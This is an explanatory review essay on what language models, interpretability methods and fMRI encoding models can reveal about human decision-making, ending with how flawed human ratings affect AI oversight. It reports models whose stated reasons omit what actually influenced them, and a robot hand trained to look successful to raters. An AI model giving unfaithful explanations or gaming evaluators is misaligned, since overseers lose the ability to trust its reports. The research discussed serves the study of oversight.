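The researchers listed 47 possible reasons and wrote each one both in words and as a formula. One reason is to prefer the gamble whose most likely outcome is better. Its formula picks one gamble from any pair whose most likely outcomes differ. A language model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, then read each report and rated, from 0 to 100, its confidence that the person had used each reason. The researchers instructed the model to ignore any mention of the choice itself.

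Fuławka and colleagues counted a reason as present if it scored at least 80, which gave a median of seven reasons per choice. In 95 per cent of cases, the person had chosen the option that most of these reasons favoured.

This is good evidence that the model understood the reports, but much weaker evidence that the reasons produced the choices, because people wrote the reasons after choosing. Someone who has just taken a guaranteed payment will probably defend guaranteed payments, whatever led her to take one. The people who sincerely explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected might also have passed this test.

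A harder test was to predict choices without using the reports that went with them. The researchers recorded how often each reason appeared in 80 per cent of the data and used these profiles to predict the rest:

| Basis for the prediction | Choices predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One profile of reasons for everyone | 65.1 per cent |
| A profile for each person | 65.1 per cent |
| A profile for each problem | 76.3 per cent |
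| Prospect theory, fitted to these data | 73.1 per cent |
| Prospect theory, with standard parameters | 74.8 per cent |

Reasons varied much more between problems than between people. For example, most participants gave cautious reasons when a problem offered a guaranteed payment. An explanation such as "she is a cautious person" may therefore attribute caution to her character when it is due to the situation.

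The result against prospect theory is less impressive than it looks, because the profile for each problem came from other people's answers to that problem, whereas prospect theory applies one formula to all 20.

The researchers also built profiles from choices alone, by counting every reason that agreed with what the person chose. These were as accurate as the profiles built from written reports when each problem had its own profile, and 3.5 points less accurate when each person had one. But they spread their weight over the equivalent of about 40 reasons, compared with 25 for the written reports. The reports therefore seem to rule out some reasons that fit a choice only by coincidence, although counting every compatible reason is bound to produce a long list.

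The model that Zhu and colleagues trained reasoned mostly in terms of expected value, which people rarely mentioned in their reports. The two studies used different gambles, and Fuławka and colleagues point out that people may find such calculations hard to put into words. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that people use the mechanisms that appear most often in a model's reasoning.

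What people say while deciding is less open to hindsight than what they say afterwards. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* analysed 44,038 transcripts of people thinking aloud about gambles, and reports that the transcripts predicted choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. Part of that advantage may come from people stating, or nearly stating, their choice before they make it.

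Models do worse when they have to supply the reasons themselves. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) compared people's own reasons for their reactions to product ideas with reasons that language models made up for them. People's own reasons predicted their reactions best, and the made-up ones often made predictions worse. The models tended to repeat a product's selling points even when the person had rejected them. For example, a model might list a product's natural image as an attraction for someone who distrusted that image.

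### Whether the text reflects the model's own computation

A model's stated reason may also not reflect how it reached its answer. In "Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then picked A more often on new questions, but justified their answers without mentioning the pattern.

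Wang summarises later research which found that reasoning models often omit factors that influenced them, and sometimes reach an answer before writing most of their reasoning. Wang also cites a 2026 paper by Yu and colleagues, which reports that rewarding correct outcomes does not guarantee that the reasoning affects the answer. Zhu and colleagues also rewarded correct outcomes, but their swap test suggests that the reasoning did affect their model's answers. Faithfulness seems to depend on the model and the task, so researchers need to test it each time.

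Asking for an explanation can also change the decision. Ge and colleagues found that having to explain their choices affected what conversational models chose, and earlier studies found similar effects in people. An explanation that a model gives while choosing may therefore not apply to the choice it would have made if it hadn't been asked to explain.

According to Feedbagel's summary *LLMs Can Describe Their Own Internal Decision-Making Processes, New Research Shows*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to give particular weights to the features of flats, loans and holidays when choosing between them. The models could then report these weights accurately, and further training improved their reports, including for kinds of decision they had not trained on. This is encouraging, but the weights guided the models' own choices, so the result does not show that models can explain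 a person's choices.

### Explaining a choice and its reverse

For a chatbot that explains a choice it already knows about, there is no prediction to check. Researchers can instead use the swapped-outcome test, giving the same model the true choice in one conversation and the reversed choice in another. Suppose a participant faced the earlier problem, with $27 for certain or a gamble that usually pays $25 and sometimes $92, and that she took the gamble. The model might write:

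| What the model learns | Its explanation (invented for this example) |
| --- | --- |
| She took the gamble (true) | She risked losing only $2, and the chance of $92 made that worthwhile. |
| She took the $27 (reversed) | She wanted a guaranteed amount and did not want to depend on luck. |

The explanation of a participant's true choice and the explanation of the reversed choice both describe the options accurately and appeal to motives that people really have. Raters who don't know what the participant chose score each explanation from 0 to 100 for how convincing it is. Researchers repeat this for many participants and compare the average score for true choices with the average for reversed ones.

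A simple comparison can mislead, because explanations of common choices may sound better. Suppose raters always give 80 to an explanation for taking the gamble and 60 to one for taking the $27, whoever the participant is. If 71 of 100 participants took the gamble, the averages are

true choices: 0.71 × 80 + 0.29 × 60 = 74.2

reversed choices: 0.71 × 60 + 0.29 × 80 = 65.8

The true explanations average 8.4 points higher, although the model has no information about any individual. When as many participants take the gamble as take the $27, both averages are 70.

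If a lead remains in a balanced sample, the explanations contain some information about what each person chose. The model might have got this information from a record of that person's earlier choices. Researchers can check by giving the model someone else's record, which should remove the lead if the record was its source.

Even then, the lead may only show that the model predicts choices well. To test the reason itself, researchers have to change the problem. Suppose the model's explanation for the participants who actually chose the $27 is that they wanted a guaranteed amount. Researchers could replace the certain $27 with an equal chance of $26 or $28. If that explanation is right, more of these participants should now take the gamble, since neither option is guaranteed. If they had refused the gamble because it would probably pay less, they should still refuse it, because its most likely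 payout of $25 is less than either $26 or $28.

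## What interpretability of large models and brain recordings shows about human minds

Researchers can test a model's stated reason from the outside by changing the gamble. They can also examine the activity inside a model that leads to its answer, and record activity in people's brains with scanners. Both methods might help them choose between mechanisms that fit the same behaviour.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

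A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, h, which every layer of the model updates. The model uses the list from the last layer to predict the next token. Researchers can plot all the numbers in a small network, but large models have thousands per token and require other tools.

A probe is a simple formula that reads one chosen piece of information from the list:

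score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

To build a probe, researchers might collect transcripts in which the shopper's experts agree or disagree, and fit the weights so that the score is high when the experts disagree. If the probe works on new transcripts, the model contains information about whether the experts disagree, though it may never use that information.

A sparse autoencoder re-describes the whole list as a combination of a few features from a large collection:

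h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activity, and its f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero. Researchers don't have to choose concepts in advance, but they must work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most. They might label one feature "the experts disagree", for example.

The features that sparse autoencoders find depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that, in one large model, autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30 per cent of their features. In "Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?" (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found that these features gave no consistent advantage over simpler probes at detecting concepts.

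To find out whether a model uses a pattern, researchers have to strengthen it, remove it or swap it for another. If h contains 3 units of a "spider" pattern and 0.5 units of an "ant" pattern, a swap changes these to 0.5 and 3 and leaves the rest of h unchanged. These interventions can also mislead. A large change may put the model into a state that never normally occurs, and a pattern may carry more information than its label suggests. The model may also recover the missing information from other activity, which would make a useful pattern look unimportant.

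These tools support different claims, and researchers need separate evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The feature is present in the model | Researchers can read it reliably from new texts | A probe detects when experts disagree |
| The model uses it | Changing it, and little else, changes the output as expected | Removing it makes the model follow the best expert even when the others disagree |
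| People use something like it | People behave as the feature implies in cases where rival accounts predict something else | Shoppers look up more ratings after seeing two experts disagree |

Experiments on the model can establish only the first two claims. For the third, the model provides a hypothesis, and researchers have to test it on people.

### A workspace inside a language model

An ambitious recent attempt to connect what happens inside a language model with human thought started from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without our awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where many of these processes can use it. This is the information people can report and reason about.

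Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. Since people can report what is in their workspace, the researchers searched for patterns that make the model inclined to say a particular word, now or later. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in h at one layer affects h at the final layer, and averages this over 1,000 texts:

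J = average of (change in final h / change in h)

word scores = W × J × h

Here W is the table the model uses to turn its final list into a score for each token. The formula leaves out a step that rescales the numbers. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to a word in one text by coincidence. The researchers call the set of patterns they found the J-space, and it accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activity.

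In one test, Claude had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the lens's readout at the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" pattern for "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

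Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, "8". This suggests that Claude identified the animal first and then used it to find the number of legs, rather than the "spider" pattern already containing part of the answer.

Other tests show that a concept can be present in the J-space without being used for the task at hand. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Claude changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" had been present in the J-space during both tasks, but only the question about the author depended on it.

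The researchers also split the pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which typically carried 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the remainder. Swapping in another concept's J-space part put that concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder. A probe could probably have read the concept from the remainder, even though that part had little influence on what Claude reported.

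Finally, they suppressed the ten most active J-space patterns at each token. Claude could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the strongest version of the suppression it got almost no two-step questions right. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

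The lens misses some of what the model represents. It can identify only concepts whose names are a single token, and the researchers can't interpret some of its readouts. They also tested whether swapping one concept would affect the answers to many different questions. Of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded, and 101 succeeded when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Swaps of number words often failed. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them there in a form that the lens can't detect.

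Anthropic invited outside researchers to respond, and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In it, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reports that he reproduced the core findings in another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to Claude, though Nanda doubts that every detail will carry over to other models.

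### What the workspace implies about people

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of workspace theory, are enthusiastic about the results. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe many similarities between the J-space and the human workspace, but also several differences:

| Property | People, according to the theory | Claude |
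| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Three or four items in working memory | About 25 word patterns, perhaps forming six ideas |
| Entry | Sudden and all-or-nothing | Fairly sudden in one test, with limited evidence of competition |
| Keeping information active | Loops of activity between brain areas | One pass through the layers, with earlier tokens still available |
| Physical basis | Probably specialised cells with long connections | Patterns spread across units that also do other work |

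To test entry, researchers blended two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". Activity in the early layers reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it switched sharply to one country or the other.

Nobody designed Claude to have a workspace, so these results suggest that training alone can produce something that works like one, without a brain's anatomy or its loops of activity. Dehaene and Naccache think a workspace may be a general solution that both brains and machines develop when they need to reason flexibly. That would help explain why people have one, if they do.

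But the results are only weak evidence that people have one. Nanda argues that any model solving problems in several steps has to store its intermediate results somewhere. If many parts of the model need the same result, storing it in a consistent form is efficient. By this argument, researchers should expect to find something like the J-space in a capable language model whether or not workspace theory is right about people.

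It is also unclear how closely the J-space matches workspace theory. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and two colleagues accept that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these form a single system, and point out that the theory also requires specialised modules that all receive the same information. They also say that J-space patterns may seem unusually influential partly because the lens selects patterns with large effects on later words.

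Another limitation is that Claude learned from text written by people, and may have picked up some of its organisation from the way they write about their reasoning. A workspace in a system with no exposure to human language would be better evidence that the problem itself favours that solution.

The findings are more useful as a source of experiments on people. For instance, Dehaene and Naccache suggest recording from many neurons in the prefrontal cortex to see whether the brain also stores reportable information as overlapping patterns. The recordings could count against the original theory, which predicted that specialised cells would store at least some of this information.

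Most of their proposals instead apply human tests to Claude. In one test, Claude read a passage that implied a concept, such as France, and had to name the concept or avoid naming it. Removing the concept from the early workspace layers hardly affected naming, but made Claude roughly five times as likely to fail to avoid naming it. Researchers could run a similar test on people by distracting them while they try to say or avoid a word. If distraction mainly disrupted avoidance, that would fit workspace theory, but also most theories in which self-control takes effort.

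### Can language models reveal how people think?

In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Chandra Sripada (2026) makes a more general case for learning about the mind from AI. Sripada argues that scientists have long believed the mind is physical but have had almost no idea how its most impressive abilities work. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought science might never explain how people can say new and appropriate things in any situation. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was similarly pessimistic about explaining general reasoning, because almost anything a person knows can be relevant to what they conclude.

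Sripada argues that language models now do both of these things well enough that nobody can call the abilities completely mysterious. Researchers can inspect, damage and retrain a working system in ways that would be impossible with a person. He accepts that people can build something without understanding it, and that explaining a language model would not by itself explain people. But he thinks models and people probably share some principles of intelligent thought, in which case understanding the models could bring researchers much closer to explaining people.

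Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin are much more critical of drawing conclusions about minds from neural networks. In *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* (2025), they contrast two ways of using these networks in science. Before about 2010, researchers mostly used them to explore what a theory of the mind implied, and some warned that a good fit to the data could never establish which explanation was true. Since then, many have treated accurate prediction as the goal, or even as what it means to understand something.

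In an earlier paper (2023), Guest and Martin identified a logical error behind many comparisons between networks and brains. Researchers assume that if a network works as the brain does, its activity will predict brain activity. They find that it does, and conclude that the network works as the brain does. By the same reasoning, a shopper who chooses B on pair 1 must be tallying, although the weighted sum also leads to B.

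A successful prediction can't prove that a network and the brain share a mechanism, but it can be evidence, depending on how likely the success would have been without a shared mechanism. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the two share a mechanism, and that a shared mechanism would lead to a successful prediction 90 per cent of the time. If networks with a different mechanism would succeed 80 per cent of the time, a success raises the researcher's estimate only to 53 per cent. If they would succeed just 10 per cent of the time, the estimate rises to 90 per cent.

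This objection barely weakens Sripada's more modest claim. A model that produces open-ended language shows that some mechanism can do so, whether or not it works the way people do. His stronger claim depends on how many different mechanisms could produce such language. If there are only a few, people and language models may well share one, but if there are many, the similarity of their output is weak evidence about how people think.

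The workspace findings don't settle whether Claude and people solve a problem by the same steps. Both may keep intermediate results in a form that many processes can use and still take different steps.

### Predicting brain activity from language models

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in each of thousands of small cubes of brain, called voxels. These changes follow changes in brain activity by a few seconds.

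An encoding model predicts these measurements from what the person sees or hears. For language, researchers often record people listening to stories, run the same words through a language model, and use the model's activity to predict the response of each voxel:

predicted response = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Researchers fit the weights and test them on held-out recordings, usually by correlating the predicted responses with the actual ones. A correlation of 0.7 means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the actual responses.

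This formula has the same form as a probe and a similar limitation. It can show that a voxel's response is related to information in the language model, but not that the brain produced the response by similar steps. The brain and the model respond to the same words, so any property of those words that affects both will help the prediction.

Centaur's developers used this approach with people playing the two-step task or reading short sentences in a scanner. Centaur's activity predicted the recordings better than Llama's did, and the developers described Centaur as the state of the art in matching human brain activity.

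Orr and colleagues call that description "serious overreach". They object that the developers have not shown how Centaur's parts correspond to the brain's systems. Researchers have tested such correspondences for some older theories of the mind.

The match could also come from the structure of the task. Suppose a brain region's response has a correlation of 0.6 with whether the player has just won treasure, and a pattern in Centaur has a correlation of 0.9 with the same event. If they have nothing else in common, the correlation between the region and the pattern will be

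0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Centaur would then predict the region's response quite well just because both register wins.

Comparing Centaur with Llama doesn't rule this out. Fine-tuning taught Centaur to predict choices, so it probably represents rewards and likely choices more clearly than Llama does. Any system that performs the task competently has to track both, whatever method it uses. A stricter test would first predict the recordings from the events of the task and the values in a standard cognitive model, then measure how much adding Centaur's activity improves the prediction.

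In 2026, d'Ascoli and colleagues presented a model that predicts brain responses to video and sound as well as language. Researchers could use such a model to try out many stimuli before paying for scans. But its predicted responses, like Centaur's predicted choices, would still need testing on people.

### Testing explanations in new brain scans

Encoding models can also help researchers find explanations that they can then test on people. Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, developed a method for explaining what a part of the brain responds to when someone takes in language. They applied it to three people, each of whom had listened to 20 hours of stories in a scanner:

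1. They built an encoding model for each voxel and kept those that predicted new recordings well enough.
2. They ran a large catalogue of phrases, each one to three words long, through the encoding model and picked out those with the highest predicted responses.
3. A language model summarised these phrases as a short explanation, such as "food preparation". It also wrote sentences to match, so that the researchers could check that the encoding model predicted a strong response to them.
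4. The language model then wrote new stories in which each paragraph focused on the explanation for a different voxel.
5. The same three people read these stories in the scanner.

If an explanation is right, the voxel should respond more to its own paragraph than to the others. The researchers tested 17 voxels in each of three people, and 41 of the 51 did so. The average increase was 0.198 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that, for most voxels, they could expect an increase of at most 0.4 to 0.7, so the explanations captured only part of what drove the responses.

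The researchers changed what people read and measured whether their brains responded as predicted, which is much better evidence than a plausible label for an encoding model. The change from listening to reading also makes it unlikely that the voxels responded only to the sound of particular words.

The short explanation may not account for the whole effect, however, because the instructions for writing the stories also included some of the phrases from step 2. The researchers looked at other voxels that had received the same explanation but were not the source of those phrases. These also responded more, by 0.14 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.19 for the original voxels. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the general topic rather than the particular phrases.

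Explanations worked better when encoding models based on two different language models agreed on which phrases a voxel should respond to. Researchers can check for this agreement before paying for more scans. When an explanation failed, the paragraph usually still matched the explanation, and the encoding model usually predicted a strong response. The researchers concluded that most failures came from the encoding models predicting the brain's responses incorrectly.

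They also used the method to search for small, unknown regions in the prefrontal cortex of two people. They tested only the regions where the encoding models agreed well:

| Person | Regions considered | Regions tested | Regions that responded as predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S02 | 582 | 73 | 47 (64 per cent) |
| S03 | 535 | 128 | 21 (16 per cent) |

Some of the regions that responded as predicted were in similar places in both people, including those for mentions of time and for words that signal dialogue, such as "said". But the success rate was much lower in the second person, so these regions need testing in more people.

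### Labels that pass the test

An explanation can pass this kind of test and still be too narrow. One voxel received the label "birthdays", but the researchers think it more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings. A story about a birthday party would produce a response under either explanation, but a story about a wedding would help to distinguish the two.

The researchers made comparisons of this sort for three regions that all respond to places. Paragraphs written for any one of them also activated the other two, so the researchers looked for explanations that applied to only one region and tested these in another set of scans. This worked for two of the three. For example, names of locations selectively activated the retrosplenial cortex. Paragraphs written from the third region's explanation, about spatial positions and directions, still activated all three.

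The explanation that worked for the remaining region, the parahippocampal place area, was "unappetizing foods". Few neuroscientists would conclude that identifying unpleasant food is the main job of a region known for responding to places. The explanation shows something about how the region's responses differ from those of two similar regions, but not what the region does with the information. The researchers warn that a different encoding model might produce a different, equally valid explanation.

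They also looked for text that would activate one part of the brain's language network but not the rest, and found none. They take this as evidence that the parts of the network do the same job. This evidence is limited by the search, which could have missed a difference that doesn't depend on the topic of the text, or one too fast for fMRI to detect.

These experiments show that what people read changes activity in particular parts of the brain. To explain a decision, researchers would also need to know whether those changes affect what people do. Suppose a voxel responds whenever the shopper reads that two experts disagree. She might use the disagreement to choose, or she might notice it and follow the best expert anyway. Researchers would learn more by disrupting activity in that part of the brain, for example with magnetic stimulation, and checking whether her choices change only when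 the experts disagree.

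## Using explanations of human judgement to oversee AI

Explanations of human judgement also matter outside psychology, because developers train and test AI systems partly on people's judgements of them. An evaluator is anyone whose judgements developers use to train, test or approve a system. In the most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators compare or rate a system's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the system further to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

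This method treats a rating as a measure of what the evaluator values, but a rating also depends on what she noticed, believed and got wrong. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it good ratings, so training rewarded looking successful.

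### A fault the evaluator does not see

Suppose an evaluator rates programs written by an AI system. All of them work, which is worth 5 points to her. Each point of simplicity is worth 1 more, and a security hole takes away 6. The system trained on her ratings has learned the first two values but not the third.

| Program | Simplicity | Security hole | True value to her | Her rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
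| X | 1 | None | 6 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | Yes, but she misses it | 2 | 8 |
| Z | 2 | Yes, and she notices it | 1 | 1 |

Y is worse than X by her own standards, but she rates it higher. A system that assumes she saw everything will work out the value of a hole, h, from her rating of Y:

5 + 3 + h = 8

This gives h = 0, as if she didn't mind security holes. A system that accounts for her missing the hole will leave h out of the equation for Y, so her rating of Y won't affect its estimate of h. It can then use her rating of Z, where 5 + 2 + h = 1, to get the correct answer, h = −6.

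Z helps the first system much less. Its best estimate from Y and Z together is the average of 0 and −6, which is −3. With more programs, its estimate will approach the true penalty multiplied by the share of holes she notices. If she notices one in ten, the estimate will be −0.6, and the system will accept a security hole to gain one point of simplicity.

Predicting her ratings more accurately would not solve this. A behavioural foundation model might correctly predict that she will give Y an 8, but that rating fits two explanations. She may have missed the hole, or she may have seen it and not minded because the program was only a demonstration. Developers should correct her rating in the first case, but doing so in the second would override what she wants. To tell these cases apart, they need to know what she believed when she gave the rating.

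### Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is much more general. They model a person as a goal, which gives every action a value, and a planner, which turns the goal into behaviour and includes all the person's errors and biases. Even an observer who knew what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the goal, because many combinations of goal and planner produce the same behaviour.

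For example, at least five accounts fit an evaluator who prefers Y to X:

| Account of the evaluator | Value to her of X and Y | How she chooses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She wants secure code but misses some holes | 6 and 2 | Picks the one she believes is higher (6 against 8) |
| She has the opposite goal, misses the same holes and picks the worse option | −6 and −2 | Picks the one she believes is lower (−6 against −8) |
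| She is perfectly rational and wants whatever she picks | 0 and 1 | Picks the higher |
| She is perfectly anti-rational and has the opposite goal | 0 and −1 | Picks the lower |
| She has no goal | 0 and 0 | Follows a fixed habit |

The second account mirrors the first, and the fourth mirrors the third. Every account has a mirror of this kind. If p(R) is the behaviour that planner p produces from goal R, and −p is a planner that reverses any goal before acting on it, then

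(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

The two reversals cancel out in every situation, so no further observation of her choices could distinguish an account from its mirror.

When theories fit equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. The mirror account's program is only a few instructions longer than the original's, so the two are almost equally simple. The last three accounts in the table are probably simpler than the first, because they contain little beyond a description of the behaviour. An accurate account would also have to specify every bias and explain, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

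The mirror result holds for any programming language that can express the reversals briefly. But Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal arguments for their conjecture that the accurate account is more complex than its rivals.

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that, despite this result, people constantly judge one another's goals and errors, and often agree. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which do not come from watching behaviour. Most people would assume, for instance, that a programmer who approves insecure code has made a mistake.

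AI researchers often assume that people follow the rule from the earlier slot-machine example, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × value). Requiring β to be positive excludes the anti-rational chooser. But the rule treats errors as random, whereas an evaluator who can't recognise a certain kind of hole will make the same error every time. Some researchers therefore include particular biases in their models, such as planning only a few steps ahead, and estimate them together with the person's goals. This can fail if the person has a bias that the researchers left out.

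Another reply is to use evidence other than behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and decides to match Bob's bet. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and think she will win because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better hand because he seems confident. If researchers could see that her decision used the cards and ignored Bob's behaviour, they could tell that she wanted the money. They would still have to assume they had correctly identified which part of her thinking represented the cards. Labels for a network's features depend on the same kind of assumption.

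Researchers can also ask people for their reasons. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* combines people's choices with their preferences about particular features. A person who says they like a mushroom for its colour and shape may be implying that its weight doesn't matter. The evaluator's silence about security would be harder to interpret, because she might not care about security or might not have checked it.

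A more direct test would be to show her the hole in Y and ask her to rate the program again. If her rating fell from 8 to 2, that would be good evidence that she had missed the hole and that it mattered to her. But somebody has to find the hole first, and that gets harder as AI systems write code that fewer people understand.

### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré turn the correction for program Y into a general theory. They assume that an evaluator cares about a list of features and gives each one a fixed value, r. Then

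true value = sum of (actual strength of each feature × r)

rating = sum of (strength she believes each feature has × r)

The three programs above are a simplified version of one of their examples. If the features are whether a program works, its simplicity and its security holes, then Y's actual strengths are (1, 3, 1), but the evaluator believes they are (1, 3, 0).

Suppose a system knows the actual strengths and what she believes, but not how much she values each feature (r). It can recover the true value of every possible output if and only if every change to r that preserves all her ratings also preserves all the true values. With only X and Y, this condition fails. The value of a hole could be −6, 0 or +100 without affecting either rating, so a system could learn to reward holes.

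A stronger condition is easier to picture. It requires the actual features of every possible output to be a weighted sum of the feature lists that the evaluator believed she was rating. Adding Z makes this possible for Y:

actual Y = believed Z + ½ × (believed Y − believed X)

(1, 3, 1) = (1, 2, 1) + ½ × (0, 2, 0)

Applying the same weights to her ratings gives 1 + ½ × (8 − 6) = 2, which is Y's true value, even though she never noticed the hole in Y.

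Evaluators therefore generally need to catch each important kind of fault at least some of the time, though they don't need to catch every instance. If no evaluator ever recognises a kind of fault, the ratings contain no information about how bad it is, even if the model of the evaluators' beliefs is perfect.

Extra assumptions can sometimes make up for missing data. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child called Alice rates stories that differ in four features, and four ratings are enough to work out what she likes. Three would be enough if researchers already knew that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons by the same amount. But if they were wrong about this, the system would get some of her values wrong.

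Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to an evaluator. Lang and Forré prove that a different model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model can, and also meets the condition for recovering values. The second requirement limits how flexible the replacement can be, because a more flexible model may allow more possible values to fit the same ratings.

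They propose building such a model from the internal activity of a large AI model:

1. Give one version of the AI model only what the evaluator could see and understand, and record its activity.
2. Find weights that predict the evaluator's ratings from this activity, as in a probe.
3. Apply the same weights to the activity of a version that understands the output fully. This should estimate how the evaluator would rate the output if she understood it too.

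The first step is the most speculative. If the evaluator lacks information, such as a view from another camera, researchers can withhold it from the AI model too. If she lacks expertise, Lang and Forré suggest telling the model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. They accept that this instruction might change what the model writes without changing what it represents internally. An earlier version might also miss different things than a person would.

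They mention Centaur's ability to predict brain recordings as more encouraging evidence, but this does not show that Centaur shares people's mistaken beliefs.

Lang and Forré's theoretical paper contains no experiments. They suggest starting tests with simulated evaluators whose beliefs researchers already know, which would be a form of model recovery. A test with people would also need a separate measure of their beliefs, such as asking evaluators what they think a program does before they rate it.

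### Describing in words what evaluators reward

Other researchers have studied real ratings to find out what evaluators reward. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) compress a set of preferences into a short list of written principles. They test the list by checking how well a language model can reconstruct the original preferences from it.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) take pairs of answers that people compared and convert the difference between the answers in each pair into a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder then re-describes this list using 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair. One language model describes each feature in words, and another checks the description on new pairs. The researchers then estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after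 allowing for the answer's length.

They applied the method to seven collections of preferences. These are some of the effects they found:

| Where the preferences came from | Feature of an answer | Change in its chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LMArena, where users compare chatbots | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF, ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
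| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 points |

On average, the features achieved about two-thirds of an ordinary reward model's improvement over chance. Some people in the Community Alignment study also wrote down why they preferred an answer. At least one active feature matched the person's reason in 60.4 per cent of cases, compared with 33.3 per cent for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore seem to capture some of what people notice, but Movva and colleagues say they can't be sure the features caused the preferences.

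When Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because three-quarters of the participants described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these preferences might still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even when it is relevant, as in answers to questions about the environment.

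Preferences also differ between people. In the same data, most participants preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. A system that treated every departure from the average as an error would be wrong about these people.

On LMArena, users often preferred an answer with harmful content to one that refused a harmful request. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded preference in the 1,000 examples where this contrast between the answers was strongest, then trained a reward model on the altered data. The model's accuracy on a set of safety questions rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent (guessing would score 25 per cent), and its scores on other abilities did not change significantly.

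This shows that a description of preferences can help developers change what a reward model learns. However, Movva and colleagues could not determine from the description whether to make the change. They had to decide that a system should not learn the users' preference for harmful answers, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

The method is also little help in cases like program Y. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, partly because the numbers they used to represent answers probably don't reflect whether an answer is correct. So the features can describe what evaluators respond to, but not the faults they miss.

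### Errors that evaluators share

Developers can reduce some errors by asking several evaluators and taking a majority vote. If three people each miss a fault 20 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will miss it only 10.4 per cent of the time. But if all three miss it for the same reason, the majority will be wrong as often as one person. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute discussed this problem in "Dodging Systematic Human Errors in Scalable Oversight" (2025). Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their evaluators.

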